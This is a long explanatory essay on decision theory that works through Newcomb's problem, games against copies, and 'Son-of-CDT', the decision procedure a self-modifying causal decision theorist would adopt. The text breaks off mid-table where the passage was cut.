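# Son-of-CDT: What a Causal Decision Theorist Would Turn Itself Into, and Whether That Is a New Theory

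## Why would an agent that follows causal decision theory want to change itself?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when it is unsure what will follow from its choice. Most decision theorists agree that it should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. They disagree about which probability to use. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability that the act would bring about the outcome, while evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of the outcome given that the agent performs the act, so the best act is the one that would be the best news.

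The two theories agree on most everyday choices. They disagree when somebody has predicted or copied the agent. An agent that follows CDT and foresees such a situation will judge, by CDT's own standard, that it should stop following CDT. "Son-of-CDT" is the decision procedure that this agent would install in itself if it could choose any procedure.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard example in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box, A, holds $1,000. An opaque box, B, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record studied the agent and put the million in B if and only if she expected the agent to take B alone. She has since left. The agent knows all of this.

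| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under EDT the value of an act *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, U(*o*) is the value of an outcome, and P(*o* | *a*) is its probability given the news that the agent has done *a*. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works this out for an agent who is 95% confident in the predictor and cares only about money. One-boxing comes to 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000. Two-boxing comes to 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. So an EDT agent takes one box.

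CDT uses the same formula but replaces P(*o* | *a*) with P(*a* □→ *o*), the probability that *o* would come about if the agent were to do *a*. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* illustrates the difference with two sentences. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is plainly true, since Kennedy was dead. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a claim about a different course of history, and most people doubt it. CDT uses the second kind of conditional. To evaluate an act, the agent imagines the world exactly as it is up to the moment of choice, changes only the act, and works out what follows.

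The contents of box B are fixed before the agent chooses, so they are the same in both imagined worlds. Let *q* be the agent's probability that B is full. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000*q*, and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000*q* + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of *q*, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison.

*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) quotes a version of the story by James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, that makes this reasoning hard to resist. A rich psychologist offers you a thousand-dollar bill on Monday. The Friday before, he paid a million dollars into your bank account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected you to take it. He has already made the deposit or not, so refusing the bill will not add to your balance.

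But people who reason like this nearly always go home with $1,000, while one-boxers nearly always go home with $1 million. Causal decision theorists accept this, and usually answer that one-boxers do better because they had better options, not because they chose better. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer than the people in economy but didn't get rich by buying the more expensive ticket.

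### Theories on which the output is what counts

Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of newer views first developed by people with a computer-science background. An LDT agent chooses as if it were deciding what its decision algorithm outputs everywhere that algorithm is run or predicted. In Newcomb's problem it takes one box, because the predictor's forecast and the agent's act both depend on that output. Arbital concedes that there is no general method yet for working out what the world would be like if an algorithm had a different output, but replies that philosophers have often relied on intuition for CDT's counterfactuals too.

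*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes one member of the family, functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. The paper compares the agent and a good predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and anyone who imagines the sum having a different answer imagines both calculators showing it.

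Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. A UDT agent compares policies, which are rules that assign an act to each possible observation. It chooses the policy that looks best before it observes anything, then follows that policy whatever it sees. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. CDT and EDT agents take both boxes, but a UDT agent leaves the $1,000, because agents with that policy are the ones who find the million.

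### A game against a copy

The same difficulty arises without a figure as strange as Newcomb's predictor. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes two identical deterministic agents playing a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each knows that the other is an exact copy, they cannot communicate, and each cares only about its own payoff.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
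|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

A CDT agent's move has no causal effect on the copy's move, so the agent assigns a fixed probability *p* to the copy cooperating. Cooperation is then worth 2*p*, and defection is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Defection is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so the agent defects. The copy defects for the same reason, so each gets 1, when both would have got 2 by cooperating. The calculation includes the outcomes worth 3 and 0, although two identical deterministic agents can never reach them.

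David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this game is Newcomb's problem, with the copy's move in place of the opaque box. The problem also arises when the copy is imperfect. Soares and Fallenstein mention an opponent who makes the same move as the agent nine times in ten. Against such an opponent, agents who cooperate average 1.8 and agents who defect average 1.2, yet the CDT comparison still favours defection by 1.

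### The same agent an hour apart

So far this is the old dispute about which agents end up richer. A different problem arises when the agent knows what decision it will face.

Suppose that at 7am a CDT agent learns that the predictor will examine it at 7:30 and that it will face the boxes at 8. In Arbital's example, the agent pays an assistant $100 to stand by with a gun and threaten to shoot it unless it leaves box A alone. At 7am this is well worth the money on purely causal grounds, because the prediction has not yet been made and hiring the assistant will cause the predictor to expect one-boxing. The agent compares $1,000,000 less the fee with the $1,000 it would otherwise get, so any fee below $999,000 is worth paying.

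At 8am, after the prediction has been made, someone unexpectedly offers to send the assistant away for another $100. The CDT agent accepts, because with the assistant gone it can take an extra $1,000, whatever box B contains. It accepts even if it believes that the predictor foresaw this too and left B empty. If it is right, it ends up with $800, $200 less than if it had never planned ahead.

The agent wants money at both seven and eight, but the events its act can still influence have changed. Soares and Fallenstein find the same reversal in the copy game. Before the copying, an agent that can rewrite itself expects a payoff of 1 if it stays as it is and 2 if it becomes a cooperator, so CDT favours the rewrite. Once the copy exists, the agent believes it cannot influence the copy's move and sees no reason to change. If it had become a cooperator in the meantime, CDT would now favour turning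 it back into a defector.

Arbital treats this as a sign of irrationality, and likens it to paying a dollar to throw a switch and another dollar to throw it back. Causal decision theorists need not agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a causalist can hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but irrational to one-box, since these are separate acts with separate consequences. Joyce similarly says that wishing to be the other type of person does not make that type's choice rational. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has described cases in which, on some versions of CDT, it is rational to choose a plan but not to carry it out. Some philosophers think of the agent at seven and the agent at eight as different selves, so money lost between them does not show that either is irrational.

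These replies defend what the agent does at eight. None of them denies that at seven the agent has good reason to restrict its later choices if it can, a point Schwarz calls uncontroversial.

### Binding, rewriting and building

Hiring the assistant is a precommitment, an earlier act that fixes or constrains a later choice. It doesn't change how the agent decides. At 8am, with the gun pointed at it, the agent still follows CDT and leaves the $1,000 because being shot is worse than losing $1,000.

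An agent that modifies itself replaces its decision procedure with one that takes one box without being threatened. This is more useful than a threat, because a threat has to fit a particular choice that the agent has foreseen, whereas a well-chosen procedure will also handle predictors and copies that the agent never thought of.

The agent might also build a successor, a separate agent with its own decision procedure. Soares and Fallenstein observe that a programmer should not write CDT into an agent that will meet its own perfect copy, and a programmer who follows CDT will agree, because they write the program before it is copied. The builder itself does not change, so it can keep two-boxing while building machines that one-box.

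People who talk about "commitment" can confuse these with ordinary resolve. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two things philosophers mean when they say that agents can bind themselves. Such agents may have extra options, which are acts that take them straight to the end of a course of action, or they may have extra willpower, so that they always do what they planned. Meacham shows that willpower doesn't help a CDT agent. If its plan agrees with CDT at every step, willpower changes nothing, and if the plan departs from CDT at some step, an agent that carries it out is no longer a CDT agent. The agent at 7am needs an extra option. Schwarz describes the resulting future self as an automaton that is sure to one-box.

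A CDT agent that wants to change itself is still not reasoning the way EDT does. Yudkowsky and Soares test this with Skyrms's smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer only 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent gives up smoking, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A CDT agent would refuse a binding contract to give up smoking, even one offered before the cancer spreads, because signing has no effect on the lesion. But it would eagerly sign a binding contract to take a single box if it could do so before the prediction, because signing can change what the predictor expects.

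### Rules that recommend other rules

The idea that a decision rule might advise against its own use is older than any of the logical theories. Brian Skyrms raised it in 1982, in a passage that Meacham quotes. Skyrms remarked that choosing a decision method for a whole series of problems, which he called a "world", is itself a decision problem, so one can apply a decision rule to it and see which rule comes out best. A rule will pick itself for some worlds, where Skyrms called it self-recommending, and a competitor for others.

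Others have had similar ideas. According to Greene, David Gauthier proposed in 1986 that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if an agent who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other disposition. *Symptomatic acts and the value of evidence in causal decision theory* examines acts that are evidence for something they do not cause. When that evidence might influence the agent's later choices, CDT may recommend against using CDT to make them. Soares and Fallenstein credit Burgess (2004) with explaining that CDT favours paying for the chance to precommit.

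Meacham made the idea precise. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every possible decision problem. A rule is self-recommending, relative to a given set of beliefs and desires, if the strategies its followers might actually carry out are among those the rule ranks highest. Some failures of this test don't reflect a flaw in the rule. For example, an agent who knows that a coin landed heads, but also knows it will forget this before it can bet, will rank "always bet heads" above anything its later self would do. Meacham therefore considers only agents who update on their evidence in the standard way, keep the same desires, and expect to go on following the rule.

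EDT still fails in the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, and CDT still fails in a case from Meacham that involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. No single piece determines whether she accepts finitely or infinitely many, so a CDT agent takes every one and ends at 1 − 10 = −9. CDT itself ranks a strategy of stopping after a hundred pieces far higher than taking them all.

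Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who had published the apple case in 2004, did not count it against standard decision theory. They argued that Eve does badly only because she cannot bind herself. Meacham replies that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem with more options, and that her success there does not excuse the bad result in the original problem. He also describes a rule under which agents do what they would have wanted to bind themselves to do, without needing to bind themselves. Soares and Fallenstein consider this rule closely related to Dai's theory.

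More recently, Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, has argued that no theory can be correct if it rules out its own use. Pettigrew's calculations concern other theories, chiefly ones that give special weight to risk or use imprecise probabilities. They assume that the state of the world does not depend on the option chosen, and they do not cover Newcomb's problem. But if the principle is right, CDT is in serious difficulty, because an agent that can rewrite itself at 7am faces the very choice Skyrms described.

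Two questions remain. The first is what the agent would turn itself into. It uses CDT to choose among all possible decision procedures, and it might not choose any of the theories above. The second is whether the agent is still following CDT when it takes one box at eight o'clock, given that it changed itself because it was following CDT.

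## What does such an agent turn itself into?

A CDT agent that can rewrite itself at 7am chooses a decision procedure the way it chooses anything else, based on what each option would cause. Yudkowsky (2008) pointed out in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* that a machine able to edit its own code, and which anticipates that it may meet Newcomb's predictor, will rewrite itself to take one box. If it doesn't know exactly what form its problems will take, it needs a general disposition that does well on them.

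This disposition is close to FDT and other logical decision theories, which are designed for Newcomb-like problems. It differs from them because the agent compares procedures by CDT's standard, which counts only the effects of installing a procedure. By 7am some predictors may already have all the information they will ever use. Installing a new procedure can't change what they know, so the agent sees no benefit in giving up money when it faces them.

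### Choosing a procedure by its effects

Write *t* for the moment of the rewrite and π for a policy. The agent gives every policy the score

V(π) = Σ U(*o*) × Pₜ(*o* | do(install π at *t*))

and installs the policy with the highest score. Pₜ stands for the agent's probabilities at *t*, and the other symbols mean what they did before.

The term "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects. As Soares and Fallenstein describe the operation, the agent finds the point in the graph that represents its act, deletes the arrows leading into it, sets it to the act under consideration, and follows the arrows leading out to see what changes. This is the causal counterfactual of the previous section in another notation. Here the act is the installation, so only things downstream of the installation can differ between policies.

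An agent that keeps CDT does a new calculation each time it has to act. At a later moment *s* it scores single acts:

V(*a*) = Σ U(*o*) × Pₛ(*o* | do(*a* at *s*))

By then it has learned more, so Pₛ differs from Pₜ. It also makes its imagined change later, so it treats everything that happened between *t* and *s* as fixed. If a prediction is based on a scan of the agent at 8am, the agent can count that prediction among the effects of a rewrite at 7am, but not among the effects of a choice at 9am.

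The same fact explains why the winning policy looks so much like LDT. Anyone who scans or copies the agent after seven scans or copies π. If the agent imagines having installed a different policy, then the scan, the prediction, the copy's move and the agent's own act all change together. An LDT agent gets this result by imagining that its algorithm has a different output. The CDT agent doesn't need to imagine that, because installing the policy is an ordinary physical cause of all four.

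The formula compares policies, although the agent installs a program. This makes no difference as long as other people respond only to what the agent would do, not to which program it runs.

### A scan at eight and a scan at six

In an example from Arbital, the predictor makes its prediction at 9am, and only the time when it scanned the agent's brain varies. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and fills box B under the usual rule.

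If the scan takes place at 8am, the predictor sees whatever the agent installed at 7am. Installing one-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Installing two-boxing has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An EDT agent would do the same calculation at the moment of choice. At 7am the calculation is also correct by CDT's standard, because the installation affects what the scan shows.

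If the scan took place at 6am, installing a policy has no causal effect on the prediction. The agent's probability *p* that box B will be full is therefore the same whichever policy it imagines installing.

| Installed policy | Scan at 8am | Scan at 6am |
|---|---|---|
| Take B only | $990,000 | $1,000,000*p* |
| Take both | $11,000 | $1,000,000*p* + $1,000 |

Two-boxing against the early scan is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of *p*. The agent therefore installs a policy that takes one box from a predictor who scanned it after seven and two boxes from a predictor who scanned it before. The predictor fills the box at nine in both cases, two hours after the rewrite, so the policy's choice depends on when the predictor scanned the agent, not on when it filled the box.

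The early predictor is as well informed as the late one because, as Arbital points out, it foresees the rewrite and so predicts the program the agent will have at nine. An agent that understands this can work out *p*. It knows that it is about to install two-boxing against early scans and that the predictor is right 99% of the time, so *p* is 0.01 and it expects to leave with $11,000. It may also know that agents who install one-boxing against early scans leave with $990,000 on average. It still installs two-boxing because nothing it installs at seven can raise *p*, which is the original argument for two-boxing applied to the choice of a program.

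The agent would include the exception because the installation can't affect a scan that is already over. Some people find this hard to believe. They argue that if the agent simply became a one-boxer, the 6am predictor would have foreseen it and the box would be full. But an agent that reasoned this way would have taken one box to begin with.

To work out what the exception is worth, suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to meet the early predictor or the late one, and that it will know which it has met.

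| Policy installed at 7am | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Always take B only | $495,000 + $500,000*p* |
| Always take both | $6,000 + $500,000*p* |
| Take B only if the scan came after 7am | $495,500 + $500,000*p* |
| Take B only if the scan came before 7am | $5,500 + $500,000*p* |

The split policy does best, but it beats plain one-boxing by only $500. If the agent could only stay as it is or become a plain one-boxer, it would become a one-boxer and gain $489,000 by its own estimate. The exception appears because Son-of-CDT is by definition the best of all procedures, and some procedures can tell the two predictors apart.

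The agent might also be unable to tell whether the scan comes before or after the rewrite, in which case it has to treat both predictors alike. Let *r* be its probability that the scan comes after. One-boxing gains $979,000 if the scan comes after the rewrite and loses $1,000 if it comes before, so one-boxing is the better policy when 979,000*r* > 1,000(1 − *r*), or *r* > 1/980. The agent will therefore install one-boxing even if it is 99.8% sure that the scan is already over.

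### Two chances to change before a game against a copy

The split at the moment of the rewrite also appears in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy. Soares and Fallenstein lay out a version with the same payoffs as before and four steps:

1. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself.
2. Somebody copies it.
3. The agent and the copy each have a chance to rewrite themselves.
4. They play one round.

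Whatever the agent installs at step 1 will be in both players, so it installs cooperation and expects a payoff of 2 instead of 1. It can't do better by having the original defect and the copy cooperate, because the players are identical and will make the same move.

Now suppose that the agent missed its chance to change at step 1 and still follows CDT at step 3. Changing its own program no longer affects the copy's, so, as with the moves themselves, keeping CDT is worth 1 more than becoming a cooperator, however likely the copy is to become one. The agent and the copy both keep CDT for this reason, and each gets 1.

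The agent at step 3 has the same power over its program as it had at step 1, and it wants the same thing. It could even see that both players would be better off if both rewrote themselves. Soares and Fallenstein object that CDT leaves out the logical fact that if one of these agents rewrites itself, the other will too.

The refusal would make sense for an outsider. Soares and Fallenstein grant that a programmer who can edit the agent after the copying should make it defect. That edit changes only one player, so the copy's move doesn't depend on it. The agent at step 3 treats its own decision as such an edit, even though the copy is running the same program and will reach the same conclusion.

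Even if causal decision theorists are right that the agent at step 3 makes no mistake, the example shows that a CDT agent with free access to its own code will not always repair itself when it notices a bad result. It will do so only if it gets that access before the copying.

### The same preferences, a different target

Soares and Fallenstein use this case to argue more generally that the common description of an agent as maximising expected utility doesn't settle what the agent will do, because the agent also needs a way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. They call the combination of preferences and a method for constructing counterfactuals an optimisation target.

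In the copying case, the agent has the same preferences at every step. At step 1 it maximises its payoff under a counterfactual that branches off at step 1, where the copy's program can still vary. At step 3 the payoff is the same, but the counterfactual branches off at step 3, where the copy's program is fixed. A CDT agent's target therefore changes over time, even if its values stay the same and it learns nothing unexpected.

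At step 1 the agent can foresee that its later self will pursue a different target. Judged by its present target, this drift is a loss, so CDT favours preventing it. Soares and Fallenstein say that a CDT agent at time *t* would modify itself so that from then on it always takes whatever act is best according to a causal counterfactual constructed at *t*. The formula for V(π) expresses the same idea by fixing both the probabilities and the point of intervention at *t*.

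The rewrite gives the agent at seven control over the choices of the agent at nine, but it doesn't settle their disagreement. The theory doesn't explain why the agent at seven should have this authority, beyond the fact that this was when it got access to its code.

The successor still responds to what it sees after 7am, even though its probabilities are frozen at that time, because a policy takes observations as its input. If the agent wants to stay dry, the best policy at 7am includes carrying an umbrella when it sees rain. Soares and Fallenstein note that responding to observations in the ordinary way is usually the best policy. The successor responds differently when somebody's earlier behaviour depended on how the agent would respond.

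Parfit's Hitchhiker, a case that Arbital discusses, is an example. An agent is dying of thirst in the desert. A selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies offers to take it to town if it will pay $1,000 on arrival. Nothing can enforce the promise, and the agent values its life at $1,000,000. Once in town, neither a CDT agent nor an EDT agent will pay, because it is already safe. A good driver can tell this in advance and leaves the agent in the desert.

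Suppose a CDT agent rewrites itself at 7am and gets lost at noon. If the driver is infallible, then as of 7am a policy of paying is worth $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $999,000 in this situation, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. When the successor reaches town, it knows that it is already safe and that paying will cause nothing except the loss of $1,000. It pays anyway, because paying in this situation was part of the best policy at 7am.

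If the agent gets access to its own code only after the driver has picked it up, the result is different. The driver has already read its face, so a policy of paying this driver is pure loss, while a policy of paying future drivers is still worth having. The agent will install a rule that pays every driver except the one beside it. (A good enough driver would have foreseen this, so an agent of this kind is lucky to be in the car.)

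Soares and Fallenstein accordingly think that choosing whole policies, one of the two main ideas in Dai's updateless theory, is essentially what CDT would recommend to stop the drift. The other main idea is to imagine the algorithm's output being different wherever the algorithm runs, and a CDT agent has no reason to adopt it. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the successor does well in all Newcomb-like problems that begin after *t* but still does badly in those that began earlier, including a form of blackmail that exploits the agent's original code.

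### The usual summary and the name

Arbital summarizes the successor as "LDT about correlations formed after 7am, CDT about correlations formed before 7am", where 7am is the time of the rewrite. A correlation here is a match between the agent's decision and something its act doesn't cause, such as a prediction or a copy's move. The successor takes such a match into account only if it arose after the rewrite, and treats earlier ones as coincidences.

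The rule gives the same verdicts for a selfish clone as it does in the four-step case. The successor cooperates with a clone made after seven and defects against one made before. Arbital adds that the successor still defects if the earlier clone also gained the power to rewrite itself at seven and used it. Both would then be running the same program at nine and would know it, yet both would defect.

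Arbital presents the line as what logical decision theorists generally think the algorithm works out to, but gives no proof. Some reasons to doubt that it is exactly right involve agents who reward particular programs, and others involve the use of a clock time. But it is a good guide to ordinary cases, and the calculations above agree with it wherever the agent knows when the scan or copying took place.

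The idea predates the name "Son-of-CDT". Yudkowsky's post of 31 January 2008 describes a machine that rewrites itself to one-box, but does not mention a cutoff. In later online discussions of logical decision theories, people described the cutoff in much the same terms as Arbital, sometimes with a calendar date in place of an hour. One participant observed that the resulting algorithm would be neither CDT nor any of the proposed alternatives, and asked whether it had a name. Someone replied that it had none and might not deserve one, since it was doubtful that anything except human philosophers would start out with CDT. Elsewhere a participant called it "CDT++", a joke on the programming language C++. Soares and Fallenstein described the procedure in 2014 without naming it.

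It is unclear who coined "Son-of-CDT", but Arbital uses it as an established term among logical decision theorists. The name applies whether an agent writes a separate successor or edits itself. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, a short companion page, describes the first case, in which a CDT agent writes the code for a new agent that it expects to face Newcomb's problem. The new agent takes one box if the predictor examines it, but takes both if the predictor instead examined the original agent and worked out what kind of successor it would write.

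### Why the cutoff never moves

According to the same page, any further agents the new agent creates will have the same cutoff, the moment when the original CDT agent wrote the new agent's code. This may seem surprising, because the original agent set the cutoff at the time of its own rewrite, so one might expect a descendant that rewrites itself at ten to set its cutoff at ten.

This is because the successor, unlike a CDT agent, judges rewriting itself by the 7am standard, as it does every other act. Suppose that a predictor scanned it at 8am, and that at 10am it considers moving its cutoff forward to 10am. With the new cutoff, it would treat the scan as settled and take both boxes. By the 7am standard, a policy that ends in taking both boxes from this predictor is worth $11,000, and a policy that ends in taking one is worth $990,000. Taking both boxes after a rewrite is worth no more than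 taking them without one, because the 8am scan can also reveal that the successor will rewrite itself at 10am. The successor therefore leaves its cutoff where it is.

The successor also has no reason to move the cutoff earlier. With a cutoff of 5am, it would take one box from the predictor that scanned it at 6am, which by the 7am standard gives up $1,000 and gains nothing. An agent that began with LDT would have taken one box, but the successor can't reach that policy through any series of changes it would approve.

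The successor may still rewrite itself for other reasons, such as to run faster on new hardware, but it will preserve the cutoff when it does. In this respect it is more stable than its parent, which would abandon its own procedure at the first opportunity. Arbital mentions a complaint among people with a computer-science background that no sufficiently advanced AI would keep using CDT for more than 500 milliseconds.

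The parent has a reason to hurry. If it puts off the rewrite from seven until ten, it will still be following CDT at ten and will set the cutoff there, so any scan or copy made in those three hours will come before the cutoff. The delay costs nothing if nobody was scanning, but in Newcomb's problem with a scan at eight it costs $979,000 in expectation.

"Son-of-CDT" names a family of procedures, one for each possible moment of rewriting. Two CDT agents with the same beliefs and values will turn into different agents if one gains access to its code at seven o'clock and the other at ten. If a predictor scans both at eight, the first will take one box and the second will take two, and they will still differ even if they can rewrite themselves again later.

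## Is the usual summary of the successor accurate?

Arbital summarizes the successor as using LDT for correlations formed after the rewrite and CDT for those formed before it. This is accurate when somebody scans or copies the agent at a known time. In several harder cases, however, V(π), the score the agent gives each policy at 7am, implies a different boundary between LDT and CDT.

### Wouldn't the agent just install LDT?

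In an online discussion of the summary, one participant doubted that the agent would choose a split rule. Suppose a CDT agent wants to maximize paperclips and expects to face Newcomb-like problems. It can stay in control, or hand control to a successor that follows either the split rule or plain LDT. It picks whichever option causes the most paperclips. The participant argued that the agent will pick the LDT successor, because that successor would win more resources than the other two options whenever a correlation is older than the handover.

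Agents who choose LDT do end up richer. Here *p* is again the agent's probability that box B will be full. For the predictor who scanned the agent at 6am, the three choices compare as follows.

| Choice at 7am | Value by CDT's reckoning | Average winnings of agents who choose this |
|---|---|---|
| Keep CDT | $1,000,000*p* + $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Install the split rule | $1,000,000*p* + $1,000 | $11,000 |
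| Install plain LDT | $1,000,000*p* | $990,000 |

The objection relies on the right-hand column, which compares agents that the predictor had reached different conclusions about. CDT ranks the options by the middle column, which holds the agent and the completed scan fixed and varies only what the agent installs, and plain LDT comes last in that column.

The participant later traced the error to their assumption that launching a successor would make the predictor revise its forecast and put the million in the box. If the predictor does revise its forecast, launching a one-boxer causes the box to be full, which makes LDT attractive to a CDT agent. But the revised forecast then depends on something that happened after the cutoff, so the split successor also takes one box and does just as well as LDT.

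Another reply in the same discussion applies however the predictor works. An agent that can rewrite itself at any time is in effect a series of short-lived agents, each choosing the next. Installing a program that will take one box a second from now is much like taking one box, and CDT doesn't treat an act differently because it happens inside the agent's head. If CDT favoured installing a one-boxer after the prediction had been made, it would also favour one-boxing at that point.

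### What the exception is worth

In an older online exchange, a critic had raised the same doubt more precisely. The critic pointed out that at seven o'clock the agent is choosing between two programs, not between boxes. One is a plain one-boxing theory, and the other is the same theory with an exception that returns the agent to its old method if the prediction was made before seven. The critic thought that even a strict follower of CDT had no motive to add the exception.

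The agent includes the clause to get the $1,000 that two-boxing adds whether or not box B is full. The critic argued that a predictor who read the code at 6:59 would foresee one-boxing and fill the box. But under CDT, the agent can't count this as a reason to leave the clause out, just as it couldn't with the 6am scan.

The critic's last point was better. Standard CDT ranks acts such as taking a box. Its usual statement doesn't include self-modification, so anyone who adds it has to decide whether the agent picks a general theory and leaves the details to that theory, or settles each of its later choices in advance. The first kind of agent never considers the clause, but the definition of Son-of-CDT assumes the second kind.

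In practice the difference may be small. The clause is worth $1,000 multiplied by the chance of meeting a predictor who relies on old information. If that chance is one in ten thousand, the clause is worth ten cents, and an agent will leave it out if writing and checking it costs more than that. The summary therefore assumes an agent that can add exceptions for free. Under that assumption, the objection fails and the split remains.

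### A date or a causal connection?

The usual summary uses a time of day to separate what the successor treats as under its control from what it doesn't. Arbital's companion page instead says that the successor acts as if it controls only things that are both correlated with its actions and causally downstream of its creation. The two versions agree about a predictor in the same room but can disagree about one who is far away.

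Suppose that the agent rewrites itself at 7am, and that a predictor four light-hours away fills or empties a box at 9am, relying on general knowledge of how machines of this type reason. No signal from the rewrite can reach the predictor before 11am, so the box will be the same whatever the agent installs, and V(π) is higher for taking both boxes. The version with a date nevertheless seems to recommend one-boxing, because 9am is after 7am. The date is also not well defined here. According to relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two events came first if light could not get from one to the other in the time between them.

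If the universe is big enough, it contains distant civilisations whose members reason much as we do. Oesterheld (2017) argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that we should take their values into account because this makes it more likely that they do the same for us. Some of these civilisations may arise long after a given agent rewrites itself, but if the agent can never affect them, its successor will still ignore the correlation between its choices and theirs.

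Causal contact with the predictor is also not enough to make the successor take one box. Suppose two predictors each fill a box at noon. One has watched the successor all morning. The other took a snapshot of the original agent just before the rewrite and has spent the morning using it to work out what the agent would become. Both reach the same conclusion with the same confidence. The successor takes one box from the first and two from the second, because a different installation would have changed what the first predictor saw but not the snapshot. When someone raised a similar case online, the person who had stated the rule in terms of time agreed that causal dependence was what mattered, and said they had given up a little accuracy to help new readers.

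A small change to the snapshot case alters what the agent installs. Suppose that before filling the box, the second predictor checks its forecast against a fresh scan, taken after the installation, and corrects any error. The contents of the box now depend on what the agent installs, so the agent installs one-boxing. With a sufficiently good snapshot, the predictor would already have forecast this, and the check would find no error. The check still matters, because without it the agent would not have installed one-boxing and received the million dollars.

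Relying on the date can also cause the opposite error. Suppose the agent was copied at 6am, and both machines load their program each morning from one shared server. The copy was made before the cutoff, so the summary implies defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But if the agent's 7am rewrite goes onto the server, it determines what both machines will do, and each gets 2 if they cooperate instead of 1 if they defect. The earlier clone cases had a different result because each player could rewrite only itself.

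### Agents who come to think alike

Many real correlations arise without scanning or copying, as when people reason alike because they had the same teachers or read the same books. In Arbital's example of voting, one vote almost never decides an election, so voting looks like a waste of time to a CDT agent. But if 900 other people are deciding whether to vote by much the same reasoning, an LDT agent imagines all of their decisions changing together with its own.

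Suppose that going to the polls costs the agent $10 and that each extra vote for its candidate is worth five cents to it. Voting loses the agent $9.95 if it counts only its own vote. If it thinks of itself as deciding for all 901 people, voting is worth 901 × $0.05 − $10 = $35.05.

A defender of logical decision theories used such an election to show how odd Son-of-CDT is. In the example, a woman who became a Son-of-CDT agent at age 20 will coordinate with her friends if they came to think alike about voting during the summer after her 20th birthday, but not if their similarity comes from spending the previous summer together, growing up together, or all being human. The defender saw no principled reason to treat the two summers differently.

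A participant more sympathetic to CDT answered that she wouldn't take either summer into account. Changing only herself does not cause her friends to vote, so she has no reason to adopt a policy that treats their votes as depending on hers.

The derivation mostly supports this answer, and two versions of a game from Oesterheld show why. Twenty players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or to defect, which gives the defector $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects. In the first version, the players are different people who happen to think alike about such problems. In the second, the agent learns in the morning that it will be copied that night and will play against its 19 copies the next day, with payouts a thousand times higher. It also receives a book on committing oneself by self-hypnosis. A CDT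 agent should read the book, because all twenty players will have any commitment it makes before the copying, so committing to cooperate raises its payout from $5,000 to $38,000.

In a variant of the first version, the players start out with different views and become alike that evening by attending the same lecture. The correlation forms after the agent's chance to rewrite itself that morning, so by the date rule it should count. But what the agent installs doesn't affect the lecture or the other people in the audience. If *m* of them cooperate, installing cooperation is worth $2*m* and installing defection is worth $2*m* + $5, so the agent installs defection. The successor therefore ignores correlations produced by a common cause, even when the cause operates after the cutoff.

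The reply goes too far, though, if it means that nothing her friends do could ever matter to the policy. People who spend a summer together also influence one another. If her friends learn how to think about voting from her, or decide whether to vote by predicting whether she will, then the policy she installed at 20 helps cause their votes. With the numbers above, a policy of voting has to bring at least 200 other people to the polls to be worthwhile. If it makes each of the 900 others ten percentage points more likely to vote, it adds 90 votes on average, and she should install a policy of staying at home. If the increase is 30 points, it adds 270 votes on average, and she should install a policy of voting.

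Her friends must also be responding to what she would really do. If they respond only to her speeches, she does best to give speeches and not vote. Her friends persuading her to think like them doesn't help either, because their votes would then have been the same whatever she installed.

### Copies that know which one they are

Arbital concludes that the successor cooperates with a selfish clone made after 7am. This holds if the two players can't tell which of them is the original. But suppose the copier paints the original red and the copy blue. The agent at 7am could then also choose a policy under which the red player and the blue player act differently.

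| Installed policy | Original gets | Copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 |
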